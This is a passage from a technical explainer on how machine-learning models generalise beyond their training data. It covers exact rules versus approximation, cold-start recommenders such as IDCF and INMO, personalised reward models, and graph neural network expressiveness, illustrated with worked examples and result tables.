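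The grasping result also relied on extra information. During training, the algorithm compared mugs only with mugs and bottles only with bottles. In a separate test, allowing comparisons between all objects raised the error from 0.027 to 0.068, although an algorithm that learned which comparisons to make lowered it to 0.024. The method also needs a meaningful way to subtract one case from another, which Netanyahu's group describes as one of its main limitations. A recommender can easily represent a customer as "like this known customer, but ten years older", but there is no obvious way to subtract one calendar program from another.

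Researchers have since applied the idea to other problems. *Known Unknowns* (2025) uses it to predict properties of materials and molecules when the property's value, rather than the input, lies outside the training range, and cautions that the original guarantee may not fully apply there. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) extends it to whole tasks. It defines a new task as reachable in one step if a change seen in training turns a known task into the new one. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) adapts the method for robots that learn by imitation from images.

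### Does only an exact rule extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues make a stronger claim for rules, arguing that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the computation that produces its answer has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They call this exactness at inference. Squaring a number is exact in this sense, apart from rounding, while a curve fitted to examples of squares is not, however closely it matches them. They present the claim as a criterion that explains known successes and failures, and say they have not proved it.

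The argument has three main premises, the first of which concerns what a fitted network does beyond its data. A common type of neural network approximates a curve with straight pieces and extends the last piece outside the training range. If such a network learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3, its slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so it predicts about 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and about 63 instead of 144 at x = 12. The same kind of network can extrapolate the absolute value |x| almost perfectly, because that function consists of two straight pieces. Some networks instead drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, but a constant is not the right rule either.

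The second premise concerns new individuals. An identity-bound model has no parameters for them, but the rule "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" applies to any family, given the facts about who is whose parent.

The third premise is that exact steps can be chained without adding error, while approximate steps cannot. Suppose step k adds an error of at most εₖ, and step j can multiply any error it receives by at most Lⱼ. After n steps, the error is at most

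Σₖ εₖ · Lₖ₊₁ · Lₖ₊₂ · … · Lₙ

If each step can add up to 0.0001 of error and double the error it receives, the total error after 20 steps is at most about 105. If every step is exact, the total error is zero.

The criterion applies only to how a system produces its answer, so the system may find its rule by any method. A neural network can suggest thousands of candidate programs as long as it does not help run the chosen one. If it does help, converting its output to a yes or no does not make the computation exact.

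In one demonstration by Rocha and colleagues, a search through possible formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from data points near the origin. The recovered formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶ on more distant points where its repeating pattern linked the answers to the training data. On the same points, a group of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, even though the true values all lie between −1 and 1. But the search could succeed only because the functions it could use included sine. When the researchers removed sine, the search still returned a formula, but it was wrong, as its poor fit to the training data indicated.

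#### The objection from successful direct predictors

The record of direct predictors on ARC is an obvious difficulty for this argument. Rocha and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who argue for committing fully to deep learning and treating the training algorithm as part of answering. With test-time training, the system makes a new approximation for each puzzle instead of relying on a rule that people built in or applying an old approximation unchanged.

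They reply that this still produces only fitted parameters, with no rule that could be executed exactly. They predict that direct predictors will succeed where an approximation is good enough and fail where a problem requires several precise steps, and they cite the experiment by Li and colleagues as evidence. They give no weight to which approach currently leads the rankings. They count the later refinement loops as rule-finding because the system ends up running a program.

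The reply explains the pattern of successes well, but it also weakens the original claim. The direct predictor correctly solved puzzles it had not been trained on, including some that the program writer could not solve. If it solved these by approximation, a correct answer to a new case does not require an exact rule. An exact rule, provided it is right, does give a reason to expect correct answers however different the new cases are from the old ones.

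The third premise also depends on how each step changes the error it receives. If each step halves that error, the limit on the error stays below 0.0002 however long the chain is. Approximate steps become unreliable when errors grow from one step to the next. This can happen when an office assistant enters a slightly wrong date and then bases five other bookings on it.

Bilinear transduction falls between the two positions. Its networks are approximations, so it does not meet the criterion, yet it was accurate on several tasks outside the training range because people supplied a structure that lets the networks work with familiar anchors and familiar differences. This supports the emphasis Rocha's group places on structure more than their demand for exactness.

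One proposed refutation is a fitted model that agrees exactly with a process it cannot represent, even when an adversary chooses the new cases. A model that is 99% accurate on those cases would fail this test. The film company would be delighted with 99%, because nobody knows an exact rule for taste in films and a good approximation is the best it can expect. But there is an exact rule for converting a meeting from one time zone to another, so an assistant has little reason to approximate it.

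### What direct answers and rules cost

Finding a rule can take a lot of computation. In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues generated up to 20,000 programs for each puzzle. To fit the contest's computing limits, they cut this to a few hundred and left out test-time training. The program-writing model then solved 14% of the public puzzles and 4% of the private ones, while the direct predictor solved 32.25% and 18%.

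The number of candidates a search must consider rises steeply with the length of the rule. A rule with three stages of three symbols each, drawn from a vocabulary of ten symbols, can be written in 10⁹ ways. If the system can solve and check each stage separately, it has only 3 × 10³ = 3,000 candidates to try. Rocha and colleagues point out that something must first divide the problem into the right stages, and that a wrong division can make the search fail.

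Once found, a rule usually takes little compute to reuse. If a search tries 20,000 programs and each takes as much compute as one direct prediction, the search starts to save compute after about 20,000 cases, assuming that running the finished program takes almost none. That would be wasteful for a single puzzle but reasonable for a calculation that the film company performs for every customer every day. By contrast, a system that uses bilinear transduction has to keep training examples available as anchors for as long as it is in use.

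A rule is also easier to audit. If the office assistant saves calendar entries by running a short program, an engineer can read the program and see whether it looks for the label "Save" or presses the button on the right. With a direct predictor, the engineer has to try different screens and infer what the model relies on. A system that applies logical rules can also return no answer when a required fact is missing and report which fact is missing. But it will then leave some cases unanswered that an approximation would have handled correctly.

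A fixed, deterministic program gives customers with identical records the same answer. Bilinear transduction chooses at random among suitable anchors, and different anchors can give different predictions unless the rank assumption holds and the networks have learned the relationship accurately. The company could prevent this by using a fixed rule to choose the anchor. A program writer can also be inconsistent if it writes a new program for each customer, so the company would need to save one program and use it for everyone. Any mistake in that program would then affect every customer to whom it applies.

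## How can a model serve a user it has never met?

Matrix factorisation, a classic method for building recommenders, learns separate parameters for each user, so it has none for a user who joins after training. Researchers call this the new-user or cold-start problem, though some use "cold start" for any user with few ratings.

### A rating as a product of two embeddings

Imagine a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Most cells are empty. In MovieLens-1M, a widely used collection of about a million film ratings, fewer than 5% of the cells contain a rating. Matrix factorisation predicts the rest by giving each customer u an embedding pᵤ and each film i an embedding qᵢ, both lists of numbers of the same length. The predicted rating is their dot product:

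r̂ᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ

Training adjusts all the embeddings together until the products match the known ratings. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean, but suppose the first stands for comedy and the second for suspense.

| | Comedy (2, 0) | Thriller (0, 2) | Comic thriller (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Clara (?, ?) | 5 | ? | ? |

Ana's rating for the comedy is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. Clara signed up after training and has given the comedy five stars. The system already has embeddings for all three films, so it only needs Clara's pair of numbers.

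### Ways to find the missing numbers

The company can add Clara's row to the table and train the whole model again. This gives her an embedding like everyone else's, but she has to wait for it. *The Limits of Graph Samplers for Training Inductive Recommender Systems* (Jendal, Lissandrini and colleagues, 2025) reports training times of up to two days for graph-based recommenders, which are more elaborate than matrix factorisation, on data with about 175,000 users and 77,000 products. Training on half the data could maintain accuracy and cut the time by up to 86%.

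Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the film embeddings fixed and fit only Clara's. Her five stars for the comedy mean that 2 × p₁ = 5, so her first number is 2.5. Her second number could be anything, so the prediction for the comic thriller could be one star or five. If she then gives the thriller one star, her second number is 0.5 and the prediction is three stars. But two numbers can fit any two ratings of these films exactly, so a careless click would affect her embedding as much as a real preference.

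Real embeddings are longer, which makes this worse. In *Towards Open-World Recommendation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) represented each user with 64 numbers in their main model for MovieLens-1M, though many users had fewer than 30 training ratings. For these users, predicted star ratings had a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.992 with directly fitted embeddings, compared with 0.944 with embeddings computed by a function that all users share. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

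Such a function is a shared encoder. It can work from several kinds of information, including profile features such as age and occupation, which require no ratings. But people of the same age and occupation may like very different films, and many customers don't fill in a profile.

It can also use the films Clara has already rated, for instance by averaging their embeddings. After she rated one comedy, her embedding would be (2, 0), and it would change as she rated more.

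A third source is the local graph of ratings. To predict whether Clara will like the comic thriller, the system takes the films she has rated and the people who have rated the thriller, removes all the names, and gives the pattern of links to a neural network. If Ana liked both the thriller and a film that Clara liked, Clara may like the thriller too. Because the pattern contains no names, it doesn't matter that Clara is new. But the system needs a separate graph for each pair of customer and film, which means 15 million graphs for 5,000 customers and 3,000 films.

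### A newcomer as a mix of known customers

Wu and colleagues' own system, IDCF (inductive collaborative filtering), describes a newcomer as a weighted mix of known "key users". Training has two stages. In the first, ordinary matrix factorisation learns embeddings for the key users and the films. In the second, those embeddings stay fixed while a network learns how to mix them. The embedding for a new user v is

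p̃ᵥ = Σᵤ cᵥᵤ · pᵤ

where u runs over the key users. The network computes the weights c in three steps:

1. It adds up the embeddings of the films that the newcomer has rated, which gives a list of numbers dᵥ.
2. It gives each key user a score, sᵥᵤ = a · dᵥ + b · pᵤ, where a and b are lists of numbers that it has learned.
3. It divides each score by the total of all the scores, so that the weights add up to 1.

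Suppose Clara's term, a · dᵥ, is 1, Ana's term is 2 and Ben's is 0. The scores are 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Clara's embedding is 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 2) = (1.75, 1.25), which predicts 3.5 stars for the comedy and 2.5 for the thriller. The full system makes four such mixes, each with its own learned parameters and random sample of 200 to 2,000 key users, and a final layer combines them.

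The second stage prepares the network for people outside the training data by treating the key users as if they were new. The network has to predict each key user's ratings from a mix of key users' embeddings. An extra loss term pushes this mixed embedding towards the one the first stage learned for that user.

In principle, a mix of key users' embeddings can be as precise as a user's own embedding. Weights of 1.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben give exactly (2.5, 0.5), the embedding that fits both of Clara's ratings, and Wu and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist under a mild condition. But the network's formula makes them difficult to find. Each score is the sum of one term for the newcomer and one for the key user, so if the scores are positive, the key users rank in the same order for every newcomer. Clara's films affect only how evenly the weight is split. If her term were 9 instead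 of 1, the weights would be 0.55 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben.

This fits the researchers' plot of the weights, where most users gave high weights to the same few key users. The most influential users tended to have long rating histories.

The sum dᵥ also leaves out the star ratings, so Clara would get the same weights if she had hated the comedy. One version of the system, IDCF-GC, makes up for this by separately averaging the films she gave each star rating and using these averages in its prediction. That may help explain why its error for new users on MovieLens-1M was 0.957, compared with 0.994 for IDCF-NN, a version without this step.

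### What being unseen cost in 2021

To measure how much worse models predict for new users, Wu and colleagues separated out the 926 of MovieLens-1M's 6,040 users who had fewer than 30 training ratings. They trained each model once with these users' ratings and once without them, then tested both versions on the same hidden ratings. When IDCF was trained without these users' ratings, it could still use their earlier ratings to make predictions, but none of its parameters had been fitted to them.

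The table lists the error when the training data includes the light users, then the error when it doesn't. MovieLens-100K is a smaller film collection, and Douban is a Chinese review site.

| Model | What it knows about a user | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-100K | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDCF-GC | Rated films and key users | 0.944 → 0.957 | 0.981 → 1.011 | 0.712 → 0.723 |
| IGMC | Local graph of ratings | 0.956 → 0.997 | 0.997 → 1.051 | 0.728 → 0.743 |
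| NIMC | Profile features | 0.995 → 1.059 | 1.065 → 1.089 | 0.745 → 0.766 |

IDCF-GC's error was only 1% to 3% higher when the light users were left out of training. The profile-based model's error rose more on MovieLens-1M, by about 6%, and that model was already less accurate. IGMC and NIMC have no parameters for individual users, yet their errors also rose, because removing the light users removes examples of how they rate films. IDCF also used different training procedures for seen and unseen users. The gap in error between seen and unseen users therefore reflects more than the lack of a personal embedding.

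### Newcomers who arrive later

In these experiments, the light and heavy users came from the same period. But a real newcomer arrives after training, when different films may be popular. In *Handling new users and items*, Jendal, Lissandrini and colleagues (2025) therefore split their data by time, so that every test rating came after the training period. They used each new user's oldest ratings as a starting history, like the choices a service asks for at sign-up.

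Each method listed 20 items for each new user. The score, NDCG@20, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user later liked appear near the top of the list.

| Method | How it represents a new user | MovieLens | Amazon books | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | The same list for everyone | 0.281 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Matrix factorisation, retrained | Own embedding | 0.342 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
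| IDCF | Mix of key users | 0.349 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| BERT4Rec | Sequence of past items | 0.348 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| GInRec | Graph of ratings and facts about items | 0.391 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| INMO | Past items, then the graph of ratings | 0.391 | 0.076 | 0.061 |

On books and on Yelp, a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses, IDCF did about as well as a list of the most popular items. It also suggested nearly the same items to everyone. On MovieLens, its suggestions covered 1.3% of the films, compared with 10.7% for INMO. Retraining did not solve the problem either. Matrix factorisation retrained with an embedding for every new user still scored no better than the popularity list on the two sparser datasets.

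INMO represents a user by summing the embeddings of the items they have chosen, scaling the sum down according to the number of items, and adding a template embedding shared by all users. A user with a short history therefore starts close to the template. Jendal and colleagues conclude that combining information from past items in a way like this is essential for serving new users and items.

The 2021 experiments seemed to show the opposite. Two methods that represent users by their items had errors of 2.28 and 2.98 stars for new users on MovieLens-1M. But always guessing three stars on a one-to-five scale gives an error of at most two, so those methods were evidently not predicting on the star scale. The newer comparison may in turn be unfair to IDCF. Jendal and colleagues attribute part of its weakness to being trained to predict individual ratings rather than to rank items, so their results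 do not settle whether mixing key users is itself a poor idea.

The scores for the three datasets aren't directly comparable because a new MovieLens user had on average 110 hidden ratings for a method to find, compared with 4 for books and 6 for Yelp.

#### Moving to another service

A system can also work without stored embeddings for items. *Inductive Transfer Learning for Graph-Based Recommenders* (Grötschla, Trachsel and colleagues, 2025) presents NBF-Rec, a model with no parameters for any particular user or item. To make recommendations for Clara, it places a signal at her position in the graph of users and items and spreads it along the links in several rounds. Details of each link, such as its rating or date, affect how the signal changes. The model then scores each item by the signal that reaches it.

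One recommendation model was trained on beauty products and general product reviews, then applied to other services without further training. On MovieLens-1M, a book dataset and Yelp, it came within 5% of a version trained on the target data. It did worse on music and location check-ins, where training on some of the target data brought the largest improvements.

Like the inductive graph models described earlier, NBF-Rec could serve the film company's second country without retraining. But it needs ratings from that country to make a prediction, and there would be none on opening day. It also repeats the calculation for every customer, which takes longer than looking up a stored embedding.

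### Language models and personal taste

People also differ in what they want from a chatbot, and one person may prefer a two-line summary where another wants every detail. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers to a request. They train it on people's choices between two answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

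Here x is the request, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Developers can then use the scores to train the language model or to select the best of several answers.

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user u a personal score by weighting K shared base functions:

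rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵤₖ · φₖ(x, y), where k = K

This has the same form as matrix factorisation. The weights w are the user's embedding, and the values of φ are the answer's embedding. The model computes φ from the text, so it can handle a new answer, but it has no weights for a new user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that standard personalised reward models generally rely on persistent user identifiers or records of past interactions.

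The remedies resemble those for recommenders. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups known users into prototypes, much as IDCF uses key users, to serve people who have given little feedback. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a shared encoder computes a new user's weights from a few examples. Cai and colleagues train shared starting weights that the system can fit to a new user with one small update.

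#### A few choices from each new user

Cai and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM contains chatbot conversations from 1,287 people, with an average of six each, and Reddit TLDR contains comparisons of summaries of online posts made by 40 people. Half of the people in each dataset took no part in training. The system then adapted to each of them using about half of their conversations in PRISM, or 50 of their comparisons in Reddit TLDR.

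In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of such small samples by adding a large pool of unrated answers. Their system estimates which of these answers a particular user would like, then trains on the estimates it is confident about as if they were real judgements.

The system needs scores that are comparable between requests, which ordinary training does not provide. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected answers to one request at 101 and 100, and those to another at 1 and 0. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first request scores much higher than the preferred answer to the second. The system therefore pushes the average score of each pair towards zero. If this worked perfectly, the scores in both pairs would become 0.5 and −0.5, and one threshold could separate the answers this user likes from those they don't.

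The next table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly for people who were not in the training data. The one-for-all model is a Bradley–Terry model without personalisation.

| Study | Dataset | Users | One for all | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | Real | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | Real | 64.3 | 70.1 |
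| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Real | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 63.2 | 71.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 89.0 | 95.5 |

Personalisation produced only small gains in the study by Cai's group. Their model was about as accurate for people outside the training data (64.9% on PRISM) as for people in it (64.8%), but this is only limited evidence that the gains carry over to new people, because there was little accuracy to lose. When the researchers removed the shared starting weights and fitted each person's weights separately, accuracy for unseen people fell to 63.1%, below that of the one-for-all model. Directly fitted embeddings had a similar problem in the film experiments.

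Averages also hide poor results for some people. The personalised model predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the tenth of unseen PRISM users with the worst results, which is worse than random guessing. Part of this is probably chance, because each person had only about three test conversations, so a few unlucky predictions are enough to put someone in this group.

Xu and colleagues report larger gains, but their size depends on the baseline. The one-for-all model scored 64.3% on Reddit TLDR in their study and 67.8% in the other study, so gains can't be compared between the two. On HelpSteer2, a general reward model with no further training reached 67.4%, and using it as the baseline would halve the gain there. Simulated users' preferences may also be easier to learn because a formula generates them. On Chatbot Arena, where each new user supplied only 12 comparisons, the method from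 Cai's group scored 77.2%, slightly below the one-for-all model.

#### A profile in words

A language model can also read a description of a person, so the system may not need any labelled choices from them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a ranker that receives only a profile of the user's content and picks the best of 64 candidate texts. On three datasets, it matched VPL, a reward model that learns from the user's labelled choices. GPO, another such method, scored about 0.005 higher than the ranker on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a text matches a reference. These results show how well a profile can replace labelled choices, but they do not isolate the effect of leaving a user out of training.

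Cai's group got less encouraging results when they tested SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of a person based on their earlier choices and adds it to a language model's prompt. For unseen PRISM users, it predicted 63.4% of choices correctly without further training and 64.5% with it, compared with 64.2% for the one-for-all model. The description can contain only what the earlier choices revealed, and a few conversations may reveal very little.

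### A user with no history at all

Most of the methods above need some data about the new user. Wu and colleagues call their test users "zero-shot", but IDCF uses those users' ratings when it makes predictions. Without any ratings or profile, the system has no basis for treating two new users differently. It can give every new user the average embedding of the key users, which in effect recommends whatever is popular.

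How well a list of the most popular items serves a new user depends on the catalogue. In the comparison by Jendal and colleagues, such a list scored 72% as high as the best method on MovieLens, but only about 15% as high on books and Yelp. The users in that test had short histories, but a popularity list doesn't use a person's history, so it should do about as well for similar users who have none.

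If a new user has filled in a profile, a shared encoder can use it. Wu and colleagues tested a version of IDCF that takes profile features as input. On MovieLens-1M users with no ratings, its error was 2.6% lower than that of the best competing method, MeLU, which learns from many users how to adapt quickly to a new one.

For language models, the fallback for a new user is the one-for-all reward model. It would score only 0.7 percentage points lower than the personalised version by Cai's group on PRISM, but 5.8 points lower than the one by Xu's group on Reddit TLDR. A chatbot user can also state a preference directly, for instance by asking for short answers, whereas Clara can only pick films.

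The film company can still choose which films to ask her about when she signs up. Her five stars for the comedy determined her first number but not her second, so asking about another pure comedy would add little. Asking about the thriller would supply the second number.

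## What does a model lose when one set of parameters must serve everyone?

A shared encoder can serve people it was not trained on, but if it receives the same information about two people, it gives them the same embedding, and the model makes the same predictions for both. An identity-bound model can learn different parameters for any two users, however similar their records. How much the shared model loses depends on how much people with the same embedding disagree, and on whether any model would have enough data to tell them apart.

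### The cost of a shared code

Let z be the code that the encoder gives a user. Suppose two customers have the same code and would rate a film 5 and 1. If the model predicts g for both, its average squared error is

((5 − g)² + (1 − g)²) / 2 = 4 + (g − 3)²

The best shared prediction is 3, which still leaves an error of 4. Neither more training data nor a larger network can reduce this error, because the model receives the same input for both customers.

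More generally, let μᵤ be user u's true rating of the film, meaning the average they would give if they could rate it many times afresh. The best prediction for a code is the average of μᵤ over everyone who has that code. The squared error that remains is the expressiveness loss:

E[ Var(μᵤ | z) ]

The loss is the variance of the true ratings within each code, averaged over users. Random noise adds further error, since the same person may give four stars today and five tomorrow. The loss is zero if everyone with the same code agrees about the film, even if they differ in every other way.

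The loss can fall very unevenly across customers. Suppose ten customers share a code, and nine would give a film 5 while the tenth would give it 1. The best shared prediction is 4.6, with an average squared error of 1.44. But the squared error is 0.16 for each of the nine and 12.96 for the tenth.

Many users share the same code when codes are built from profile features. Ten age bands and 20 occupations allow only 200 combinations, so the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M would average about 30 per code.

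### Two pairs of customers that a model can confuse

Wu and colleagues give two small counterexamples, one for models that use profile features and one for models that use local graphs of ratings. In both, a rating is either positive or negative.

In the counterexample for profile features, Dina and Emil are the same age and have the same job. Dina liked film 1 and Emil disliked it. A third customer, Farid, has rated films 1 and 2, and the system has to predict what Dina and Emil will think of film 2. A model that uses only age and job must make the same prediction for both. A local-graph model can tell them apart because the link to film 1 is positive in Dina's graph and negative in Emil's. It couldn't do this if the company recorded only what people watched, since both links would then look the same.

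The counterexample for local graphs concerns film 3, which only Farid has rated. These ratings produce the problem:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | + | − | ? |
| Emil | − | + | ? |
| Farid | + | + | + |

With the names removed, Dina's graph shows a customer who liked one film and disliked another, and a second customer who liked both of those films and the one in question. Emil's graph is identical, so the model makes the same prediction for Dina and Emil.

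Wu and colleagues argue that matrix factorisation can solve this case because Farid's tastes resemble Dina's and not Emil's. If the two graphs match exactly, though, Farid agrees with Dina exactly as often as with Emil on films 1 and 2, so evidence of that resemblance has to come from outside the local graph. For instance, film 1 may be a comedy and film 2 a thriller, and Farid's ratings of dozens of other films may show that he mostly enjoys comedies. Matrix factorisation uses those ratings to learn his embedding, but the local graph leaves them out because neither Dina nor Emil has rated those films.

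### Can a mix of known customers avoid the loss?

Wu and colleagues claim that IDCF, which represents new users as weighted sums of key users' embeddings, has the same capacity as matrix factorisation. Their proof that suitable weights exist assumes that the key users' embeddings span the whole embedding space. Any other embedding is then a weighted sum of them, so if personal embeddings can fit the new users' ratings with an error below ε, some set of weights can too.

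The theorem allows a free choice of weights for each newcomer, but the deployed network has to compute them from dᵥ, the sum of the newcomer's film embeddings, which leaves out the star ratings. If Dina and Emil are both new and have rated the same 20 films in opposite ways, they get the same embedding. Suitable weights exist for each of them, but no function of dᵥ can give Dina one set and Emil the other.

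This problem is hard to see in the counterexamples because they use positive and negative ratings. The formula for dᵥ includes only films with a rating above zero. If a dislike counts as −1, disliked films are left out, and Dina and Emil get different sums. On a scale of one to five stars, every rating is above zero, so disliked films are included too. The basic version, IDCF-NN, would therefore fail to distinguish two newcomers in the profile-features example, which Wu and colleagues say IDCF can handle. IDCF-GC can tell them apart because it also uses the star ratings.

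Adding up embeddings can lose information even without star ratings. With the film embeddings used earlier, the sum for a comedy and a thriller is (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The sum for two comic thrillers is also (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), so we cannot tell from the sum which pair a customer watched.

In practice, few people rate the same films in opposite ways, and much about people's tastes can already be inferred from the films they choose to watch. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is small. The table gives the rating error (RMSE) for users with fewer than 30 training ratings, with those ratings included in training. Each IDCF version appears below the personal-embedding model it is based on.

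| Model | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-100K | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, personal embeddings | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.705 |
| IDCF-NN | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.712 |
| Graph network, personal embeddings | 0.947 | 0.989 | 0.706 |
| IDCF-GC | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.712 |

IDCF-NN's error was about 1% higher than its counterpart's on all three datasets. IDCF-GC, which uses the star ratings, had a slightly lower error than its counterpart on two of them. One would expect this if the missing star ratings caused some of IDCF-NN's extra error, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

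#### What more key users cost

A second theorem by Wu and colleagues concerns the opposite risk, that a flexible model fits its training ratings well and predicts others badly. It limits the gap between the error on the training ratings and the error on other ratings by the same people. If those people have n training ratings each on average, and there are Mₖ key users, the main term of the limit is of order

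2LHB · √(2 ln Mₖ / n)

Here L measures how quickly the loss changes with the prediction, B is the largest possible prediction, and H is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of a user's weights.

More key users can represent more varied tastes, but they also loosen this limit. The effect is small because the number of key users, Mₖ, appears inside a logarithm. Going from 200 key users to 2,000 raises the main term by only about 20%, while collecting four times as many ratings per person halves it.

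The theorem assumes that no weight is negative, which rules out some of the mixes that give IDCF its full capacity. Clara's embedding of (2.5, 0.5), for example, required weights of 1.5 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben. The proof extends easily to negative weights, with 2Mₖ in place of Mₖ. But the absolute values of Clara's weights sum to 2, compared with 1 for an ordinary average, so H and the main factor in front of the square root both double. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the model represents tastes more extreme than those of the key users.

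The limit is too loose to predict actual errors. Its main term is about 7.5 stars with 5,114 key users (as in the MovieLens-1M experiment), 30 ratings per person, L = H = 1 and B = 5, yet the rating scale spans only four stars. The limit also doesn't apply to newcomers, only to further ratings by people whose ratings the model trained on.

In an experiment with IDCF-NN, having more key users did not raise the error for newcomers. The error was 0.990 when Wu and colleagues kept a random 97% of users as key users, and 1.026 when they kept 57%. When they instead kept the users with the most ratings, the error stayed between 0.988 and 0.995 over the same range of group sizes. Random removal also discards more training ratings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of key users.

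### Nodes that a network cannot tell apart

Graph neural networks have a similar limit. In each round of a message-passing network, every node uses the same rule to update its list of numbers from its neighbours' lists, and the order of the neighbours does not affect the result. Bahi attributes both the strengths and the characteristic failures of these networks to these two properties.

Suppose twelve customers each have two friends, and the company knows nothing else about them. Six of them form two groups of three mutual friends, and the other six form a ring. All twelve start with the same numbers, and so do their friends, so their numbers remain identical after any number of rounds of updates from their friends. The network must therefore make the same prediction for everyone about whether their two friends know each other. The correct answer is yes (1) for six customers and no (0) for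 the other six, so the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

Real nodes usually carry more information, but they can still start out alike. In a PyKEEN model that first describes each node by its link types, a Danish thriller and a Brazilian comedy may start with the same description because both have links for director, language and genre. Later rounds can separate them only if their neighbours differ in ways the network can detect.

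#### Why identifiers do not transfer easily

Numbering the customers makes it possible to tell whether a customer's friends know each other. Suppose customer 1 has friends 2 and 3. In the first round, each customer receives their friends' numbers, and in the second, they receive their friends' lists of numbers. If number 3 is on customer 2's list, customers 2 and 3 know each other. Any numbers work as long as each customer has a different one.

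Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, use a similar construction to prove that identifiers add power, but they found that trained networks came to depend on the particular numbers. They gave each node 64 random numbers as an identifier and drew new ones throughout training. They scored each network by how often its most common answer for a case appeared across 10,000 random assignments. A network that used identifiers properly would score 1, but most scores fell during training. One network, which predicted whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, scored 0.50 on its training data and 0.53 on test data. The lowest possible score for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, so its answers depended almost entirely on arbitrary numbers.

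They also proved that a network can ignore the particular identifiers on every training graph and still depend on them on a new one. Making every layer ignore the identifiers would remove all the extra power they provide. Their method, ICON, instead penalises the network during training if two random sets of identifiers produce different outputs at the last layer, but lets earlier layers use them. This brought scores close to 1 and often improved accuracy on new graphs.

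Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, study how much power node identifiers can add to a network whose answers must not depend on the identifiers' values. If the update can be any function and each node adds up its neighbours' messages, a network with identifiers can detect any property that depends only on a node's surroundings within a fixed distance. But most neural networks are continuous, so a tiny change in the input cannot make the output jump. They prove that identifiers add nothing if a continuous network must give a strictly positive output for yes and a strictly negative one for no.

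The example of the friends shows why. Suppose the group of three is numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the six customers in the ring are numbered 1, 2, 3, 1.001, 2.001 and 3.001 in order. Each customer in the ring then has almost the same number as someone in the group of three, and their neighbours' numbers almost match too. If the network's output for the group is clearly positive, its output for the ring must also be positive once the numbers are close enough. Whole-number identifiers avoid this because different numbers are always at least 1 apart.

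A personal embedding is an identifier that training has given a meaning. A company entering a new country can number its customers there, but its old data contains no information about what customer 57 likes. A rule such as "check whether these two links lead to the same person" can carry over.

### When even the types of links are new

Knowledge-graph foundation models, which predict missing links, must handle graphs whose entities and link types are both new to them. A model might be trained on film data with links such as "directed" and "acted in", then applied to a graph of video games with links such as "developed" and "voiced". ULTRA, a well-known example from 2024, has no parameters for particular link types. It describes each type by how it connects to the others, for instance whether "developed" links end at entities where "published by" links begin.

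*How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (Huang, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that NBFNet, which stores parameters for each link type, can distinguish strictly more links than ULTRA, which shares its parameters across link types. This holds for graphs with the link types NBFNet was trained on, as it has no parameters for new ones.

ULTRA uses only information about how pairs of link types meet. Huang and colleagues built a framework, MOTIF, that can also use patterns of three or more link types, and tested it on artificial graphs with two classes of link type. The classes differed only in whether k + 1 types met at a single entity. ULTRA and versions of MOTIF limited to patterns of k or fewer types were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while versions with patterns of k + 1 types were right every time.

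Richer patterns made much less difference on real data. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over 51 graphs that the models had not trained on. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's list, so a perfect score is 1.

| Patterns available to MOTIF | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| None | 0.082 |
| One pattern of two link types | 0.361 |
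| All paths of up to two link types | 0.370 |
| All paths of up to three link types | 0.378 |

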